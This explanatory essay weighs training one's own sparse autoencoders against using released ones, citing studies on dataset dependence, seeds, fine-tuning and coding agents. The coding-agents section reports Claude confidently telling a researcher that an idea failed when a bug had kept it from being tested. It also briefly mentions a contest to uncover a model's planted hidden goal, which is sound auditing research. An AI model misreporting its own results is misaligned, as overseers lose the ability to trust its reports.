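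SAEs then did badly in practical tests. In the team's own experiment on detecting harmful requests, linear probes did much better than SAEs. Other groups had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team didn't consider any one of these results decisive, but the pattern worried them, because if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

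Nanda's guide for newcomers, from September 2025, goes further and says the field is at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research. He means papers that slightly improve the design, show that SAEs can be applied to something, or pick a task just to see how SAEs do on it. He includes some of his own papers. He still recommends three kinds of work:

- attribution graphs, which are maps of circuits made with transcoders
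- new ways of learning dictionaries, if they differ substantially from SAEs or fix a known fault, as Matryoshka training does
- using SAEs as one tool in a project with a purpose of its own, above all when you don't know what you are looking for.

His favourite example of the last of these is a contest that Anthropic ran. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and several teams competed to discover it. A team with an SAE won. A team that relied on black-box methods, which study only a model's behaviour, came second, ahead of another interpretability team. The result is therefore encouraging for SAEs but doesn't settle much.

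By this standard, Chopra's question is a better use of an SAE than another classification test, because nobody knew beforehand which latents fine-tuning would change. It also illustrates how much checking such exploratory work needs. Nanda doesn't apply the standard to a beginner's first few projects, which he thinks people should do purely to learn.

Nine months after deprioritising SAE research, the team released Gemma Scope 2. It had reduced its research into better SAEs but still thought existing ones were useful for investigating strange behaviour. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability can get by on little computing power partly because an SAE or transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, but can then be used many times with little compute. A public release lets the most people use them without repeating the training. The release also includes new transcoders, which people need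 for the attribution graphs that Nanda recommends.

### The case for more optimism

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls giving up on SAEs "an overcorrection", while admitting that SAEs were no help in their own research. agarriga argues that SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, and that nobody will fully understand these models without finding those concepts. Many latents are uninterpretable, but a good share are interpretable, and many simple concepts have a latent that predicts them well.

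By agarriga's estimate, SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in the activations. Researchers who trace circuits can allow for this by adding an error term, the difference between the real activation and the SAE's reconstruction. If the error term matters a lot for some behaviour, the SAE has missed something relevant to it. This makes an imperfect SAE usable for tracing circuits, though the error term doesn't show what the SAE missed.

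Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to how Nanda's team interpreted its probing results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because classifiers that rely on a few concepts may not generalise better than ones that use everything. He would rather see tests in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with o1 ranking the latents instead of a person. It improved the SAE probes on two of the three datasets they tried, but three datasets are too few to settle the matter.

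Nanda reports other replies in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some people think SAEs could catch up with probes in a year and overtake them the year after. He says this could be true but is impossible to refute. Others have always wanted SAEs mainly for finding things nobody thought to look for. He agrees that this second group has less reason to be disappointed, since SAEs have done best at that, but he still thinks the field put too much into one technique.

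## The case for training your own

The two main reasons to train your own SAE are that you learn how SAEs work and that the released ones may not suit your model or data. Nanda's advice to newcomers is mostly about learning, and he co-wrote some of the best evidence that a released SAE can be a poor fit.

### What training teaches

The features an SAE finds depend on the width, sparsity, text and learning rate that its makers chose. Downloaded SAEs show you only the results of those choices, but you can see how much each setting matters by training a dozen SAEs on a one-layer transformer and changing one setting at a time. Width usually makes the most difference. Restarting dead latents improves reconstruction and makes L0 jump for a while before it settles. Some standard precautions may have no visible effect at this scale. For example, SAEs trained on unshuffled activations can turn out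 as good as the others, although large projects put some effort into shuffling.

Training your own SAE also helps you understand details that are easy to skip when reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists decoder normalisation among the details SAE training is sensitive to. Suppose an SAE uses the older L1 penalty, and one of its latents has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1. Training can change these to a strength of 1 and a length of 2. The reconstruction stays the same and the latent's penalty halves, but the SAE is no sparser. To prevent this, the training code can hold every direction at length 1, as McDougall and colleagues did by rescaling the directions after every update. A learner who leaves out this step will see the penalty fall while L0 stays the same, and will probably remember why the step is needed.

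One reader who replied to Nanda's guide agreed that beginners should avoid projects that need a lot of computation, but said that experience such as fine-tuning a model on several GPUs builds engineering skills that industry employers want.

All this is plausible, but it rests on people's experience and not on any comparison of learners.

### The cost of one small SAE

You can learn most of this from one small SAE, or a handful of them. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's SAELens guide, makes the most enthusiastic case for training your own, and says that training a real SAE is not daunting, though it may sound so. A decent SAE for a real language model typically takes a few hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

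The guide includes code for a sample run on a one-layer model with 21 million parameters. The SAE has 16,384 latents and trains on 30,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. To adapt the code, you change the model, the layer and the text. You can copy the other settings from the configuration file of any published SAE trained with SAELens.

A small research project might use 400 million tokens and a model whose activations have 1,024 entries. At four bytes per number, the activations come to:

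400,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.6 terabytes

That is about a seventieth of what one site in Gemma 2 9B required, and you don't have to store it. SAELens can stream the text from the internet, run the language model on it as it arrives, and keep only a small buffer of activations. With the sample settings, the buffer holds 64 batches of 16 passages, each 256 tokens long, and takes about one gigabyte. Storing all the activations makes sense mainly if you want to train many SAEs on them.

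Beginners probably shouldn't start with Gemma Scope's recipe. Decode Research finds that the original JumpReLU loss works well only with a lot of data, ideally 2 billion tokens or more. It describes another design, BatchTopK, as easy to train. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 averages k during training and there is no λ to tune.

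A sensible exercise would be to train three SAEs with k at 20, 50 and 100, then retrain one with a different random seed. This fits into one of Nanda's short projects and shows most of what can go wrong. It won't teach anyone to run a cluster, but people who want that skill can practise on fine-tuning.

### Coding agents

Coding agents can now do much of the work of training and improving SAEs. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), David Chanin describes leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs overnight. Claude trained them on artificial activations with about 16,000 known features, and each SAE took 20 minutes on one GPU. By morning Claude had raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately latents detect the true features, from 0.88 to 0.95. A day later, with occasional input from Chanin, it had raised the score to 0.97, matching a supervised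 probe. Claude took one of the improvements from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of.

The improvements are harder to confirm on real language models, where Chanin's results have been mixed. Benchmark scores are noisy, so each change needs testing with several seeds and sparsity levels, which he says can easily cost more than $1,000. He also suspects that Claude fitted its design too closely to the one artificial model.

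In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) set agents a similar task on two real models, Pythia-160M and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each attempt had 20 rounds of up to an hour on two H100 processors, or at most 40 processor-hours. In the attempt they highlight, an agent running Claude Opus 5 cut reconstruction error by 28.8% to 53.8% compared with standard designs. But the new SAE took about 40 times as long to fit and did worse on a test that alters individual features. Lange and colleagues conclude that the lower error doesn't establish that the new SAE is more interpretable.

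Agents therefore weaken the argument that training takes up too much of a beginner's time. They can write the code, wait for the runs and start again, and they can follow a ready-made set of instructions for using Decode Research's library. They do little to reduce the computing bill for training a full set of autoencoders. Someone also has to notice when a result is wrong. In one of Claude's experiments, a bug prevented the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. Chanin caught the mistake because he knew what to check.

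Agents have also made released SAEs easier to use. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the best latent in Gemma Scope for each of 20 concepts. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, compared with 85.56 for latents chosen by experts. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that separate a concept from similar text, but they often misinterpreted their own measurements. If agents speed up both training and downloading, downloading an SAE still takes fewer resources than training one. And beginners who hand the whole job to an agent miss most of what they were supposed to learn by training an SAE.

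### When the training text doesn't fit

The strongest reason to train your own SAE is that a released one may represent a concept badly if the concept was rare in its training text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* using the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's activations associated with declining a request. The project began with Krzyzanowski's finding that a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B spread this direction over many latents.

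The team trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Both had 32,768 latents, identical settings and 400 million tokens of training text. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE explained more of the variance on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on web text |
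|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The difference was much larger for refusal. The team calculated the refusal direction r from 64 pairs of instructions, by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. For each SAE, they ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the two groups. They then took the top k and used linear regression to find the weights a_j that best rebuilt r from the latents' directions d_j:

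r ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_k d_k

It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than one latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's top latents were also easier to understand. Two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. One of the web-text SAE's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE of this size to learn a latent for them. A much wider SAE might, but they didn't test one. Their study covers one concept in one small model, with an older SAE design and a single SAE per dataset. They note, though, that Tom McGrath reported a similar advantage for chat data with Llama 3 8B. They had hoped that people could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely. When a released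 SAE fails, they recommend considering one trained on text from the relevant domain.

That advice makes sense if you want to find and read latents, but it is less convincing if you want a classifier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Nanda's team, tested whether a lack of chat data explained why SAEs had done badly at detecting harmful requests. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it.

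Both methods helped about equally. But on 3,850 prompts chosen to differ from the training examples, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to ordinary linear probes. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. For this task, a probe that takes minutes to fit would have worked better than an improved SAE that took several weeks to train.

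### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

Many released SAEs were trained on base models, but most people want to study chat models. To measure how much this matters, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions.

Switching from ordinary text to chats raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Compared with SAEs trained on the chat models, the total loss was about 9%. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation. Changing the text mattered more than changing the model, and Kissane and colleagues had found the same for refusal. In their test, an SAE trained on the base model with chat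 data beat one trained on the chat model with web text.

An SAE can have a low average reconstruction error and still represent the concept you care about poorly. When Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from 64 latents of their base SAE, the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction. Their method may explain part of the shortfall, since it used only latents that were more active on harmful requests and allowed no negative weights. Even so, anyone who plans to use a base model's SAE should test it on their own concept rather than rely on its average reconstruction error.

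### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs can also learn different features when the model, text and settings are all the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialise them. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The pattern held in three language models. Older ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token.

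Overall scores vary much less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for several SAE designs, each trained with five seeds on only 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. For one design, classifiers using a single latent had an average accuracy of 0.765 across 113 datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds. Two SAEs can probably be equally useful on average even if they divide up the activations quite differently.

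This matters most when a finding depends on one latent. If you find a latent for fiction, or find that none exists, an SAE trained with another seed might give the opposite answer. Training a second SAE checks this directly and is a good use of a small training run. For Gemma 3 you may not need to, because McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained with extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four main depths of each model. If you started with a different width or L0, you would have to repeat your search at theirs.

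### Models without released SAEs

Neither Gemma Scope set covers Qwen3, Nanda's default model family. *Qwen-Scope* has since filled part of that gap with SAEs from Alibaba, Qwen's developer, including one for the base version of Qwen3 1.7B. The Qwen Team has used its SAEs to classify toxic text and study why models unexpectedly switch languages. Chanin's SAEs cover Gemma 4.

Some models will always lack released SAEs, including any you fine-tune yourself. Chopra, who studied fine-tuned models, lists the quality and layer coverage of the available SAEs as a basic constraint on the method. The original model's SAEs are still worth trying, since they often transfer well. If they fail or don't exist, training one SAE on a middle layer of a small model takes an afternoon to a few days. Tracing a circuit requires transcoders at every layer, so it is usually better to switch to a model that already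 has them.

### Fine-tuning a released SAE

Starting from a released SAE and training it further on your own text is often the best option. For chat models, Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. They found no significant difference in how well the SAEs detected harmful requests when they tried variations such as starting from the chat model's SAE or adding the probe's training prompts to the mix. Restarting some of the latents before fine-tuning didn't improve detection either, and it may have made the latents harder to interpret.

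McDougall and colleagues used the same approach for the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a second public collection. Anyone studying ordinary conversations with Gemma 3 can therefore download these SAEs. Further fine-tuning is more likely to help with specialised text, such as chemistry papers or a language that is rare in the original data.

There is a practical snag. Gemma Scope's training code divides every activation by a constant C, so that the average squared length is 1. Before releasing the SAEs, the team built C into the weights so that users could apply them to raw activations, which means you can't read off its value. Fine-tuning on raw activations would upset the balance in the loss. If C were 100, squared errors would be 10,000 times as large as they were in training, and the old λ would hardly penalise extra latents at all. *Building Auditable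 AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) solves this by estimating C from a sample of N activations:

C ≈ √((‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_N‖²) / N)

Restoring the constant C allowed the project to reuse Gemma Scope's learning rate, batch size and λ. The project fine-tuned SAEs of width 16,384 at four layers. Gemma Scope 2 also builds C into its weights, so the same correction applies there.

Fine-tuning can change any latent, so the Neuronpedia page for latent 2017 may no longer describe latent 2017 in your version. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes a way around this. It freezes the released SAE and trains a second, smaller one to predict the first one's error on text from the new domain. Adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction:

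x̂ = x̂_released + x̂_new, where x̂_new ≈ x − x̂_released

The experiments cover Russian text, chemistry and United Nations debates. The old latents keep their meanings and indices, so only the new ones need labels. But the second SAE can learn only from what the first one failed to reconstruct. If the released SAE spreads a concept over 32 latents, as the web-text SAE did with refusal, there may be little error left to learn from, and the concept will stay spread across them. In that case, it is better to fine-tune the whole SAE and check the labels again.
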